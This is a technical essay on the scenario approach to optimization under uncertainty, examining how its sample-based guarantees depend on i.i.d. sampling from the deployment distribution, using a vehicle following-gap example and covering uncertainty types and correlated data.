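# When sampled scenarios represent deployment: the assumptions behind scenario guarantees

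## What a scenario guarantee says and where its assumptions enter

The scenario approach is a method for choosing a design when some of the conditions it will face are uncertain. An engineer collects or simulates a finite number of situations, finds the best design that works in all of them, and then applies a theorem that bounds how often this design will fail in situations outside the sample. Researchers introduced the method in the mid-2000s, largely for controllers, the devices or programs that direct a machine's actions from moment to moment. It has since spread to prediction, finance and machine learning.

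Two older methods had the same aim. In robust optimization, the designer looks for a solution that meets the requirement in every possible situation. In chance-constrained optimization, which dates to work by Charnes and Cooper in the 1950s, the designer puts a probability distribution on the situations and tolerates failure in a small fraction of them. Both usually lead to intractable computations. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) starts from this difficulty and proposes drawing N situations at random, imposing the requirement on those alone, and working out in how large a share of the remaining situations the solution could violate it.

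A scenario is one sampled instance of everything uncertain that the controller may meet, such as a sequence of wind gusts or a stretch of traffic. A scenario program is the optimization problem that imposes the requirement on all N scenarios. The violation probability V of a design is the probability that a new scenario makes it break its requirement. Whether this probability is a physical frequency or only a weighting of cases depends on where the scenarios came from. The designer fixes two numbers in advance. The risk level ε is the largest acceptable violation probability, and the confidence parameter β is the allowed probability of drawing N scenarios that lead to a design with V above ε. A scenario guarantee is the statement that, with probability at least 1−β over the draw of the scenarios, V is at most ε.

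The scenarios come from a sampling distribution, while the situations the controller meets in use follow a deployment distribution. The basic theorems use a single symbol, P, for both. They also assume that the scenarios are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one comes from the same distribution and none influences another.

### The following-gap example

For example, a vehicle might have to keep a fixed gap θ to the car in front. Each run, such as one braking episode, has a smallest gap ξ that would have avoided a collision. This gap depends on the speeds, the brakes, the road surface and the driver ahead. The engineer has N sampled runs with needed gaps ξ₁, …, ξ_N. A large gap wastes road space, so the engineer picks the smallest θ that covers every sampled run, which is the largest of the N values. The violation probability V is the probability that a new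 run needs a gap larger than θ.

If ξ has a continuous distribution, the probability that V exceeds ε is exactly (1−ε)^N. With ε at 1%, 459 runs bring this probability below 1%, while 458 are not quite enough. After 459 runs, the engineer can state with 99% confidence that the chosen gap will be too short in at most 1% of new runs. The proof is short and uses each assumption at a different step. Let q be the gap that a run in deployment exceeds with probability exactly ε (the smallest, if there are several).

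1. V exceeds ε exactly when θ is smaller than q. This is only the definition of V, but it ties q to the deployment distribution.
2. θ is the largest of the N sampled values, so θ is smaller than q exactly when all N values lie below q. Here the scenarios must be fixed before the design. The engineer settles which runs count, and how many, without looking at the resulting θ, drops no run for being inconvenient and does not keep adding runs until the answer looks good.
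3. The probability that all N values lie below q is the product of the N separate probabilities. This step is independence.
4. Each of those probabilities equals 1−ε. This step needs a common distribution: all the runs must follow the same one, and it must be the deployment distribution that defined q in step 1.

The product is (1−ε)^N. If single values of the needed gap have positive probability, for instance because the gaps were rounded to whole metres, the product is at most (1−ε)^N, so using (1−ε)^N is conservative.

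Lowering β by a given factor takes far fewer extra runs than lowering ε by the same factor. Cutting β from one in a hundred to one in a billion raises the number of runs from 459 to 2,062, while cutting ε from 1% to 0.1%, with β left at 1%, raises it from 459 to 4,603. This is why published guarantees so often have confidence levels that look absurdly high next to their risk levels. But a small β protects only against an unlucky draw, and even a β of one in a billion doesn't help an engineer whose runs all come from the wrong road.

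### Designs with more than one variable

Few designs consist of a single number. A more sensible vehicle would let the gap grow with its speed v, as a + b·v, and the engineer would choose a and b to make the gap at a typical speed as small as possible while still covering every sampled run. This design has two decision variables. The general result for d variables is due to Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*:

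P(V > ε) ≤ sum from i = 0 to d−1 of C(N,i) ε^i (1−ε)^(N−i)

Here C(N,i) is the number of ways to pick i items out of N. The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For d = 1 it reduces to (1−ε)^N. The speed-dependent gap has d = 2, and the same two 1% limits require 662 runs.

The theorem holds for convex programs, roughly those in which any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Convexity matters because it limits the number of what Campi and Garatti call support constraints, which are scenarios whose deletion would change the solution. A convex program in d variables has at most d of them. The fixed-gap example has one, the run that needed the largest gap, and the engineer would get the same θ without the other 458 runs. Those 458 are rather like a test that the design passed without having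 been fitted to it. With more variables, the design can depend on more of its scenarios, which leaves fewer to act as a test.

For problems that almost always have exactly d support constraints, the bound is an equality, so no better bound can hold for all convex programs. Campi and Garatti give the example of finding the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that contains 1,650 random points in a plane, a problem with three variables. The strip contains at least 99% of the probability with confidence of about 1−10⁻⁵. An earlier bound gave a confidence of −47.4 for the same strip.

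A solution often has fewer support constraints than variables, but an engineer cannot count them afterwards and substitute the smaller number for d. Garatti and Campi (2023), in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*, construct a two-variable problem in which the solution violates almost every new scenario whenever the count is one. The overall guarantee still holds because such draws are extremely rare. This means that β describes the procedure of drawing scenarios and designing from them, and does not transfer to a particular data set once the engineer has looked at its features.

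A separate formula uses the observed count, and its confidence is again taken over all possible draws. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, build on a version of it that no longer needs convexity. Still assuming i.i.d. data, they certify properties that the designer never imposed, such as a stability margin, from the same data that produced the design.

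### The average violation

A simpler result than the two-layer one gives the expected violation probability. In the fixed-gap example, a new run violates the design only if it needs a larger gap than all 459 sampled runs. By symmetry, each of the 460 runs is equally likely to need the largest gap, so the expected violation probability is 1/460, about 0.22%. For convex programs in d variables, Calafiore and Campi proved that this expected probability is at most d/(N+1).

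The symmetry argument does not require independence, only that every ordering of the 460 runs is equally probable. Its result is also weaker, because the 0.22% is an average over all the data sets that the engineer might have collected, and the gap from any single data set may have a V well above or below it. Half of the data sets give a V under 0.15%, and just under one in a hundred give a V over 1%. Calafiore and Campi first obtained a two-layer guarantee from the average by Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a multiple of its mean. For the gap example, this method requires 9,999 runs, whereas the exact formula requires 459.

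The right figure to quote depends on the use. Someone who collects new data and redesigns every day will experience something close to the average. A manufacturer that draws one data set and ships one gap setting to every vehicle has the same V for years, so the two-layer statement is the relevant one.

### What "distribution-free" means

The proof above does not use the shape of the distribution of ξ. Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021), in *The scenario approach*, demonstrate this with a simulated medical example, in which a band with three adjustable parameters predicts the severity of a disease from a simple test. They drew 100 patients, fitted the narrowest band that contained them all, computed its true violation probability, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then repeated the whole experiment with a quite different relation between test and severity. The band suited the second relation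 much better and was far narrower, but the violation probability followed the same distribution in both experiments, with a mean of 3/101. Under the theory, the violation probability has less than a one in a thousand chance of exceeding 11%, and it never did so in the first 1,000 repetitions.

Authors call the bound distribution-free because the engineer need not know P, or even be able to describe it. Calafiore and Campi point out that P has two roles, because the scenarios are drawn from it and it is also the probability measure used in V to evaluate the design. The bound holds for any P, provided it is the same P in both roles.

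Suppose that on dry roads the needed gap follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 metres, so a gap of 46 metres fails in 1% of runs. If rain doubles every needed gap, a wet run needs more than 46 metres whenever the same run on a dry road would need more than 23, which happens 10% of the time. The certificate from 459 dry runs is still correct for dry roads, but nothing computed from those runs would show that the failure rate is ten times higher in rain.

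### Learned controllers that rely on the bound

These conditions matter more now that engineers use scenario bounds to verify neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to check by other means. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) train a neural certificate for systems whose motion includes continuous random noise. The certificate is a function of the system's state. If it satisfies several inequalities everywhere, then with at least a stated probability the system reaches its goal before entering an unsafe region. One of their methods checks the inequalities by dividing the state space into cells, which took about 32 hours on a five-dimensional benchmark. The other draws random states as scenarios and adjusts only the last layer of the network, which turns the task into a linear program. This took 2.8 seconds with 100,000 states, and the method also handled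 ten dimensions.

At a confidence of 1−10⁻⁹, the 100,000 states gave values of ε between 0.056% and 0.13%, and a million states made them ten times smaller. But ε bounds the share of states, under the sampling distribution, at which the inequalities may fail. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the stated probability of reaching the goal holds only if the inequalities hold at those states too. The states a moving system visits are not drawn from the designer's sampling distribution, so it could spend much more than 0.13% of its time in the region where the inequalities may fail.

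Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, use scenarios to check a finished design. They infer from measurements which systems are plausible, draw many of them, and simulate the control law on each. If none of K simulations fails, the violation probability is at most δ with confidence 1−β, where (1−δ)^K = β. This is the same formula as in the following-gap example. If a gap chosen beforehand has no failures in 459 fresh runs, its violation probability is at most 1% with 99% confidence, the same guarantee as for a gap designed from 459 runs.

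The paper states the conditions for its guarantee more explicitly than most. The true system must be a draw from the assumed model. The sampled systems must be independent, but the algorithm that generates them produces correlated ones, so the paper suggests keeping only widely spaced samples or restarting the algorithm for each. The control law must not depend on the scenarios that test it, so testing several candidates requires new scenarios each time and dividing β among the attempts.

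*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the bound with whole tasks as scenarios, so the guarantee concerns a new task from the same distribution. The policy's true performance on a task can't be observed, so the paper uses a lower confidence bound from trial runs instead. *From Global to Local* (2026), which verifies learned estimates of the states a system can reach, uses the same convenient sample-size formula as Kong and colleagues, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d). For the fixed gap, this formula gives 1,122 runs, more than twice the number needed.

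Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) observe in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that i.i.d. data normally require a separate trajectory of the system for every sample. Collecting these trajectories on real machines is slow, costly and disruptive, so the approach mainly suits simulators, which is why so many of these scenarios are simulated. Simulation is the easiest way to get independent samples, but it puts in doubt whether those samples follow the same distribution as the deployed system.

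### Where the assumptions fail

In the following-gap example, the guarantee can go wrong in these ways:

- The engineer takes V for something it does not measure, for instance reading 1% of sampled runs as 1% of journeys.
- The runs come from a few long drives, so that neighbouring runs resemble each other and 459 of them carry less information than 459 independent ones.
- The engineer sees where the first gap rule fails, revises it, and certifies the new rule on the old runs.
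- Deployment differs from sampling by an amount that the engineer can at best limit. The guarantee then has to hold for an ambiguity set, a whole set of distributions, often all those within some distance of the sampled one.
- The runs come from a simulator whose brakes and drivers are not quite like real ones.
- Nobody knows the future operating conditions, and the sampling distribution is the engineer's own choice.
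- The failures that matter are too rare to appear in 459 runs, or the engineer goes looking for them on purpose and the sample no longer follows P.
- Roads, vehicles and driving habits change after the engineer has collected the data.
- The gap itself changes the traffic, because other drivers cut into a long one. The uncertainty is then no longer exogenous, meaning that its distribution depends on the controller in use. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) builds this dependence into the scenario program.

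## What the violation probability is a probability of

A run can need a large gap because the driver ahead brakes hard, which happens only on some runs, or because the vehicle's own brakes are weaker than anyone realises, which affects every run. Engineers call variation from run to run aleatory uncertainty, and they call ignorance of a fixed fact epistemic uncertainty. The violation probability V combines both into a single number, so a V of 1% can describe very different situations on the road.

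Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The category therefore depends on the model. In a model of one particular vehicle, uncertainty about the strength of its brakes is epistemic, because a workshop could measure it, but in a model of a whole fleet, the same brakes are part of the aleatory variation between vehicles.

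In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) instead treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the observer. In one of their examples, a structure with a mean strength of 50 and a mean load of 20 (standard deviations 10 and 4) fails with probability 0.27%. If the engineer is unsure of those four numbers, the failure probability becomes a range. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition is more useful for scenario guarantees, because the engineer decides what to sample and therefore what V measures.

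The distinction matters for a fleet of vehicles because it changes the advice, although some doubt that it is worth making. A National Academies Press review of earthquake-hazard analysis calls the distinction's dependence on the chosen model undesirable and questions whether users need the distinction for their decisions. A nuclear-safety report from PNNL, a US national laboratory, cites the view that an unclear category is unimportant if it doesn't affect the conclusions that matter for a decision. One can check this by reclassifying the uncertainties and seeing whether the advice changes.

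### Two fleets with the same violation probability

Suppose 10,000 vehicles make 100 trips each, and count each trip as one run. In a uniform fleet, every trip independently fails with probability 1%. In a mixed fleet, 99% of the vehicles never fail and 1% fail on every trip. Both fleets have about 10,000 failed trips in a million, but about 63% of the vehicles in the uniform fleet have failed at least once (1 − 0.99^100), compared with 1% in the mixed fleet. The manufacturer of the mixed fleet could find the 100 faulty vehicles by test-driving each vehicle once, then recall them. A recall would not help the uniform fleet, because only a longer gap would reduce its failures.

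Real fleets lie in between. If the vehicles' failure rates differ but average 1% per trip, the share that has failed after 100 trips is between 1% and 63%. For instance, it is 10% if a tenth of the vehicles fail on a tenth of their trips and the rest never fail.

Now suppose the engineer picks 459 vehicles at random and records one run from each. The 1% guarantee holds for either fleet, because V is the probability that a random trip by a random vehicle fails, and the proof uses nothing else about the runs. Garatti and Campi (2021) explain in *The risk of making decisions from data* that P describes the mechanisms through which uncertainty appears, and that the scenarios can belong to any set. The theorem therefore covers run-to-run variation, hidden faults and any mixture of them. For the same reason, the 459 runs contain no information about the mixture. A second run from each vehicle would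 provide some, because both runs fail with probability 0.01% in the uniform fleet and 1% in the mixed one.

What V measures depends on what the engineer counts as one scenario:

- With one run from each of 459 vehicles, V is the share of trips that fail across the fleet.
- With 459 runs by a single vehicle, V is the share of that vehicle's trips that fail, and the result doesn't carry over to other vehicles.
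- With 100 trips by each of 459 vehicles, where the engineer keeps only the largest gap that each vehicle needed, V is the share of vehicles that fail at least once in 100 trips.

The last option takes 45,900 runs and leads to a longer gap, but it limits to 1% the figure that was 63% in one fleet and 1% in the other.

Without collecting more data, an engineer with only one run per vehicle can still get a loose bound on the share of vehicles that fail often. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) starts from a scenario bound over random states and random disturbances together, then separates the two with Markov's inequality. Applied to the fleet, the same step shows that if 1% of all trips fail, at most 10% of the vehicles can fail on 10% or more of their trips, and at most half can fail on 2% or more.

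The situation is worse when the whole fleet shares the unknown fact. Suppose all the vehicles run the same braking software, and the engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it makes every trip fail. The expected share of failed trips is again 1%, but either every vehicle fails or none does. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent, and that analysts who model it wrongly may overlook this. Test runs could reveal the flaw, but the engineer could not use them to estimate the 1%, because they all use the same software.

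To include such a fact in the scenarios, the engineer has to draw it from a distribution that expresses a degree of belief. Lefringhausen and colleagues do this when they draw plausible systems from a Bayesian model. Only one real system exists, and their V is the probability, given the measurements, that this system violates its requirement. V can also be unrelated to chance in the world. For a deterministic system, Samari and colleagues read ε as the fraction of the state space over which the designer tolerates violations.

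### What the confidence parameter refers to

Samari and colleagues also separate randomness in a system's behaviour from randomness in the draw of the data. The confidence parameter β concerns the draw of the data, so lowering it does not make any trip safer.

The 99% confidence describes how often the procedure produces a gap with a V of at most 1% across repeated draws. It is not the probability that the particular gap the engineer has obtained meets that limit. In the earlier dry-road example, a gap of 46 metres fails on 1% of runs. In about one draw in 290, the largest of 459 values is below 44 metres, so the resulting gap has a V above 1.2%. The procedure still has 99% confidence, even though anyone who knew the distribution could say with certainty that this gap misses the 1% limit.

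The probability that this particular gap is acceptable, given the data, is a posterior probability. Calculating it requires a prior, which weights the possible distributions before any data come in. The scenario guarantee uses no prior, which is why it holds for every P. If the gap is designed from the scenarios and the needed gap has a continuous distribution, the posterior probability that V exceeds ε averages β over all possible draws, whatever the prior. For a single data set, it can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

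When a gap is fixed in advance and then tested, the two readings can differ widely even on average. Suppose developers propose 10,000 gap settings, of which 100 never fail and 9,900 fail on 1.1% of runs, and each setting gets 459 fresh test runs. All 100 good settings pass, and so do about 62 bad ones. So 38% of the passing settings break the 1% limit, even though fewer than 1% of the bad settings pass. A customer wants to know the 38% figure, but β limits only the share of bad settings that pass.

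### Objections to a probability of a probability

Samari and colleagues see the inner of the two probabilities as the problem for safety-critical systems. A bound on V covers most situations but still allows rare violations that could be critical, and no finite number of scenarios reduces ε to zero. One probability nested inside another is also hard to explain to whoever has to approve the system.

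Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, prefer a one-level statement, the expected violation probability, as a guide to actual safety because they find it more intuitive. For convex programs, this expectation is at most d/(N+1). But because it is an average, it does not protect against rare violations or an unlucky data set.

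Another reply removes the inner probability by assuming a limit on how fast the requirement can change. Suppose the needed gap depends only on speed, up to 40 metres per second, and changes by at most 3 metres for each metre per second. If the engineer makes 40 runs at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 39.5 metres per second, every possible speed is within 0.5 of a tested one, so the largest gap from these runs plus 1.5 metres is enough at every speed. Samari and colleagues give the general condition that the design must meet its requirement at every sample with a margin at least as large as the Lipschitz constant (the fastest rate at which the constraint can change) times the greatest distance from any point to the nearest sample.

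When random samples replace the grid, ε disappears from the guarantee but β remains. A violating region with probability at most ε cannot contain a ball with probability greater than ε. Every violating point is therefore near a point where the requirement holds, and a large enough margin compensates for the difference between the two points.

Both versions need a bounded range of conditions, a known limit on the rate of change, and factors that determine the outcome. A grid also quickly becomes impractical, since five factors with 40 values each would take more than 100 million runs. If the needed gap follows an exponential distribution, any finite gap leaves some probability of violation.

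### Models that keep the two kinds apart

A designer can also model the two kinds of uncertainty separately. A Markov decision process (MDP) models a system that moves from state to state with probabilities that depend on the chosen actions. In an uncertain parametric MDP, these probabilities also depend on parameters, which have their own distribution.

*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a drone that carries a load across a valley. One scenario is one day's weather, and within the day the wind still pushes the drone at random. The requirement might be that the drone reaches its target with a probability above 99%, and the guarantee bounds the share of days that meet this requirement. V is therefore the probability that a day's weather fails the requirement, and the randomness within a day is already counted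 in the probability of reaching the target.

If the engineer sets the required success probability at the worst value among N sampled days, a new day meets it with probability at least β^(1/N), at confidence 1−β. (Badings and colleagues write β for the confidence.) With 100 days, this formula, also used in the following-gap example, gives 95.5% at 99% confidence. If the engineer fixes the requirement beforehand and 20 of the 100 days violate it, the bound drops to 62.2%. Neither figure depends on the size of the model, and one of Badings and colleagues' drone models had 900 random parameters. Both figures require that the operator see the weather and adapt to it, so the result concerns whether each day has a good strategy, which may differ from day to day.

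Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, want one policy for all conditions. They also treat the transition probabilities as unknown, even in the sampled environments, and estimate them from up to a million simulated flights in each. Using 300 environments set aside for verification, they show with 99% confidence that their drone has less than a 71% chance of success in at most 2.7% of environments. Knowing the success rates exactly would have lowered this bound to 1.5%, so the estimation loosens it by a noticeable but moderate amount. The chance of success actually fell below 71% in about 0.3% of environments.

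From this result, an operator can see that failure within ordinary environments is a much bigger problem than the occasional bad environment. Multiplying the two layers together would give an overall success rate of at least 69%, but the operator could not use that figure to separate the two sources of failure.

Other models do not use a scenario guarantee over the parameters. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) only requires the transition probabilities to lie in a given set, and looks for a policy that is robust over that set. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the transition probabilities as random variables and scores each policy with a risk measure chosen to match the designer's aversion to bad outcomes. Badings and colleagues object that set-based methods can be too pessimistic when they treat the uncertainty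 in each state separately. Such methods allow for the worst wind wherever the drone is, even though the weather in different parts of the valley is related.

### A deployment that happens only once

So far, each probability has referred to a population of trips, vehicles or days. But someone driving home tonight in the rain makes one trip, which belongs to many populations at once. The probability of a single event depends on the class one puts it in, and the event itself doesn't determine which class is right. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

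Suppose a tenth of all runs are wet, and rain doubles the gap each run needs. With the dry-road distribution from before, a gap of 55 metres fails on about 1% of all runs, 0.4% of dry runs and 6.4% of wet runs. The failure probability for tonight's wet trip is 1% if we count it among all runs, 6.4% if we count it among wet runs, and would be different again if we counted it among wet runs by this vehicle. Narrower classes fit the case better but contain less data, and the narrowest contains only tonight's trip.

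Frequentists answer that V is a property of the class, not of the individual trip. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* describes frequentist reliability as the long-run proportion of systems that meet the requirement when many enter service with random loads, shapes and materials. A single deployment may still contain a long run, since a fleet in one city can make millions of trips. But those trips all share the city's climate and the same brake design, so they don't average over either. A frequentist who wants a violation rate for this city needs runs from it, because runs from a random sample of cities give a rate for cities in general, which may be far from the rate in this one.

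Imprecise probability allows a set of distributions instead of requiring a single one. Li and colleagues describe the probability box, or p-box, which sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability that a quantity stays below each possible value. The failure probability then becomes an interval. If the engineer has no idea how many runs will be wet, the 55-metre gap has a violation probability between 0.4% and 6.4%, and the gap must be about 92 metres to bring the upper limit down to 1%. *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports an emerging consensus among engineers that ordinary probability should be used for variation and possibly some other method for ignorance.

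Li and colleagues point out that p-boxes are coarse. They don't show which values inside the interval are more plausible, and they have no built-in way to narrow it with new data. Where data keep coming in, Li and colleagues favour a hierarchical Bayesian model, with a subjective probability over the unknown parameters and an ordinary one for the variation. For tonight's driver, such a model could turn the interval into a single figure, but that figure would depend on the weight the engineer gave to rain, whereas the 6.4% upper limit holds even if every run tonight is wet.

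## Correlated scenarios: trajectories and mixing processes

Engineers often collect driving data by leaving a recorder running, so the runs come from a handful of trips and neighbouring runs resemble each other. But the proof for the following-gap example multiplies N probabilities, which is valid only if the runs are independent.

As an extreme example, suppose the needed gap is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 metres, and a logging fault copies the first run into all N rows of the file. Each row on its own still follows the right distribution, but the largest value in the file is a single draw. V exceeds 1% whenever that draw is below 99 metres, which happens with probability 99%, whether N is 459 or a billion.

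Real recordings are less extreme. Suppose the file holds 459 moments from 9 trips, and the needed gap stays the same within each trip because the vehicle, road and weather don't change. The file then contains nine independent values, and V exceeds 1% with probability 0.99^9, or 91%. An engineer who puts N = 459 into the formula would report this probability as 1%.

In a third case, the needed gap at each moment repeats the previous one with probability 90% and is otherwise a fresh draw. Let q be the gap that a fresh draw exceeds with probability ε. All N values of this "sticky" sequence lie below q with probability (1−ε)(1−0.1ε)^(N−1). For 459 moments and an ε of 1%, this probability is 63%. The engineer needs 4,594 moments to bring it below 1%, ten times as many as with independent runs.

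Correlation can also help. If the engineer takes 100 runs, one from each hundredth of the distribution, one of them always lies in the top hundredth, so V is at most 1%. But this requires knowing the distribution, and recorded trips are rarely spread so evenly.

Current software leaves it to the user to deal with correlation between scenarios. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a toolbox for convex scenario programs, accepts uploaded files of sampled trajectories, but the theory behind its guarantees assumes i.i.d. data.

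### Stationary, exchangeable and mixing sequences

A sequence is stationary if shifting any stretch of it in time leaves that stretch's joint distribution unchanged. It is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Every infinite exchangeable sequence is stationary, but the moments of a drive can be stationary without being exchangeable, because neighbouring moments resemble each other and shuffling would separate them. The copied file has both properties, so neither is enough for the scenario guarantee to hold.

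What the copied file lacks is forgetting. The usual way to measure this is the β-mixing coefficient, which has nothing to do with the confidence parameter β:

β(k) = sup over n of E[ sup over A of |P(A | past up to n) − P(A)| ]

Here A ranges over all events that concern only moments n+k and later. The coefficient β(k) is the largest change that knowing the past can make to the probability of such an event, averaged over possible pasts. A sequence is β-mixing if β(k) goes to zero as k grows. For independent runs β(k) is 0, for the sticky sequence it is 0.9^k, and for the copied file it stays at 1. Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, distinguish exponential mixing, as in the sticky sequence, from the slower algebraic mixing, where β(k) is at most a constant times 1/k^r.

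### Blocking

If a sequence forgets, then moments that lie far apart are nearly independent. Mohri and Rostamizadeh turn this into a guarantee with a technique that they credit to Bernstein and Yu:

1. Cut a trajectory of n moments into 2μ consecutive blocks of a moments each, so that n = 2aμ.
2. Set every second block aside. The μ blocks that remain have a moments between them.
3. Replace the remaining blocks with imaginary ones that look the same inside but are independent of each other. By a result of Yu's, this changes the probability of any event by at most (μ−1)β(a).
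4. Apply a theorem for independent data to the μ imaginary blocks, and add (μ−1)β(a) to the probability that the guarantee fails.
5. Treat the blocks from step 2 in the same way, which doubles the total.

For the following gap, a simpler version of blocking is enough. The proof uses only μ moments spaced s apart, but the design can still use every moment, because extra moments can only lengthen the gap. Then V exceeds ε with probability at most (1−ε)^μ + (μ−1)β(s). In the sticky sequence, 494 moments spaced 114 apart bring this bound just below 1%. The trajectory must then contain about 56,000 moments, twelve times the 4,594 that the exact calculation requires. Blocking requires so many more because it uses only the mixing coefficients, so its bound must also hold for less favourable sequences with the same coefficients.

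The bound of Mohri and Rostamizadeh covers a whole class H of candidate models or designs at once. With probability at least 1−δ, every h in H satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + C_μ(H) + 3M √( ln(4/δ′) / (2μ) ), where δ′ = δ − 4(μ−1)β(a)

R(h) is the expected loss on a fresh draw, and R̂(h) is the average loss on the data. C_μ(H), the empirical Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class H can fit random noise at μ spaced points. M is the largest possible loss, which is 1 if a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, and δ serves as the confidence parameter. The last two terms contain the effective sample size, μ = n/(2a), in place of the number of moments n.

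For a scenario design, R̂(h) is zero, but the bound is still loose. With δ at 1%, the last term alone falls below 1% only when μ exceeds about 270,000, because it shrinks in proportion to 1/√μ. That rate suits a class whose members may fail on some of the data. The formula for the following gap uses the fact that the design fails on none of the data.

The bound also requires δ to be greater than 4(μ−1)β(a), since otherwise δ′ is not positive. With independent sampling, high confidence required few extra runs, and 2,062 runs were enough for a confidence parameter of one in a billion in the gap example. Suppose an engineer wants the same confidence from a trajectory with 2,062 blocks. In the sticky sequence, the blocks must be at least 283 moments long, compared with 130 for a δ of 1%, so the trajectory roughly doubles in length. But if β(a) is 1/a², the minimum block length rises from 908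 to almost 2.9 million moments, and the trajectory needs about 12 billion moments.

Changing the block length doesn't solve this, because shorter blocks raise β(a) and longer ones leave fewer blocks. For one family of classifiers under algebraic mixing, Mohri and Rostamizadeh choose the number of blocks that roughly minimises their bound. With a million moments and β(a) = 1/a², that number is about 2,800, and δ must exceed 36%. Using fewer blocks would allow a smaller δ but give a looser bound.

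### Estimating how fast a sequence forgets

All of this assumes that the engineer knows β(a). McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms*, complained that researchers assumed mixing without testing it and had no method for estimating the coefficients. Estimating β(a) is difficult because it compares the entire past with the entire future, and no finite data set shows that joint distribution. McDonald and colleagues approximate β(a) with histograms over a short memory, and show that the approximation converges to the true coefficient as the memory grows.

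*Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021) gives estimators that converge for every stationary ergodic process, in which a single path eventually shows every kind of behaviour at its proper frequency. But convergence alone doesn't bound the error for a trajectory of a given length. Grünewälder and Khaleghi (2024), in *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes*, obtain error rates for processes whose next step depends only on the current state and whose dependence on the past decays exponentially fast. If the number of states is finite, the expected error after n steps is of order log(n)/√n.

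Blocking needs far more precision than that. The calculation for the sticky sequence used a coefficient of about 0.000006. Estimating β to within that amount would take about 27 billion moments, ignoring the logarithm and all constants. In practice, an engineer would estimate β at short lags, where it is large enough to measure, and extrapolate. The guarantee then depends on the assumed rate of decay.

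Other books of bounds use the φ-mixing coefficient, which takes the worst case over pasts instead of the average. *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ₁-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients* (2026) is about estimating a sum of these coefficients from a single trajectory. No such method can detect dependence on something that never varies in the recording. Every row of the copied file is the same number, so an estimator given only that path cannot distinguish it from a truly constant sequence, whose mixing coefficients are zero. The copied file is not ergodic, so the theorems don't cover it, but the engineer can't learn that from the file either.

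If separate runs are possible, the engineer can avoid estimating the dependence between samples. *Sample Average Approximation for Stochastic Optimization with Dependent Data* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) describes the multiple replication approach, which restarts the process for each sample, runs it for s steps and keeps only the final state. The samples are independent, but a small s leaves them biased towards the starting conditions, and a large s discards most of the computation. Choosing s well again requires some idea of how quickly the effect of the starting conditions fades.

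A less wasteful option for recorded driving is to keep only the largest gap needed on each trip, as in the earlier example with whole vehicles. If the trips are independent, 459 of them are enough to support the original guarantee without a mixing coefficient.

### The next run and a fresh run

Independence also makes the design as likely to fail at the next moment of the trajectory that produced it as on a fresh run, with a new driver on a new day. When scenarios are correlated, the two probabilities can differ. In the copied file, the design never fails on the next row but fails on a fresh run with an average probability of 50%. After 459 moments of the sticky sequence, it fails at the next moment with probability 0.21% and on a fresh run with probability 2.1%.

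A controller that recalibrates itself during a trip needs the first answer, but V is always about a fresh run.

For exchangeable data, the average bound d/(N+1) still holds for the next run, because the symmetry argument does not require independence. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, extends that argument to any design determined by a few of its scenarios. If the design from the first N runs fails on the next run, that run must help determine the design for all N+1 runs, because otherwise removing it would leave the design unchanged. At most d runs help determine that design, and the new run is no more likely to be one of them than any other run. If the design rule may also discard r runs, the bound becomes (r+d)/(N+1). An engineer who always drops the five largest gaps out of 459 therefore gets a bound of 6/460, or 1.3%.

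The same argument does not bound V. In the copied file, V averages one half rather than 1/(N+1), and it exceeds 1% with probability 99%. Calafiore therefore states the results about V only for i.i.d. scenarios. Calafiore builds on work by O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, whose *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) likewise remarks that exchangeability could replace independence for some of its results, but not all.

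Machine learning engineers often shuffle the recorded moments and hold some back as a test set. Shuffling makes the moments exchangeable, so the test is fair for other moments of the same trips. With 460 moments from the nine trips described earlier, a held-out moment almost never fails, because the training set almost always includes other moments from its trip. A new trip fails with an average probability of one in ten, which holding back whole trips would have revealed.

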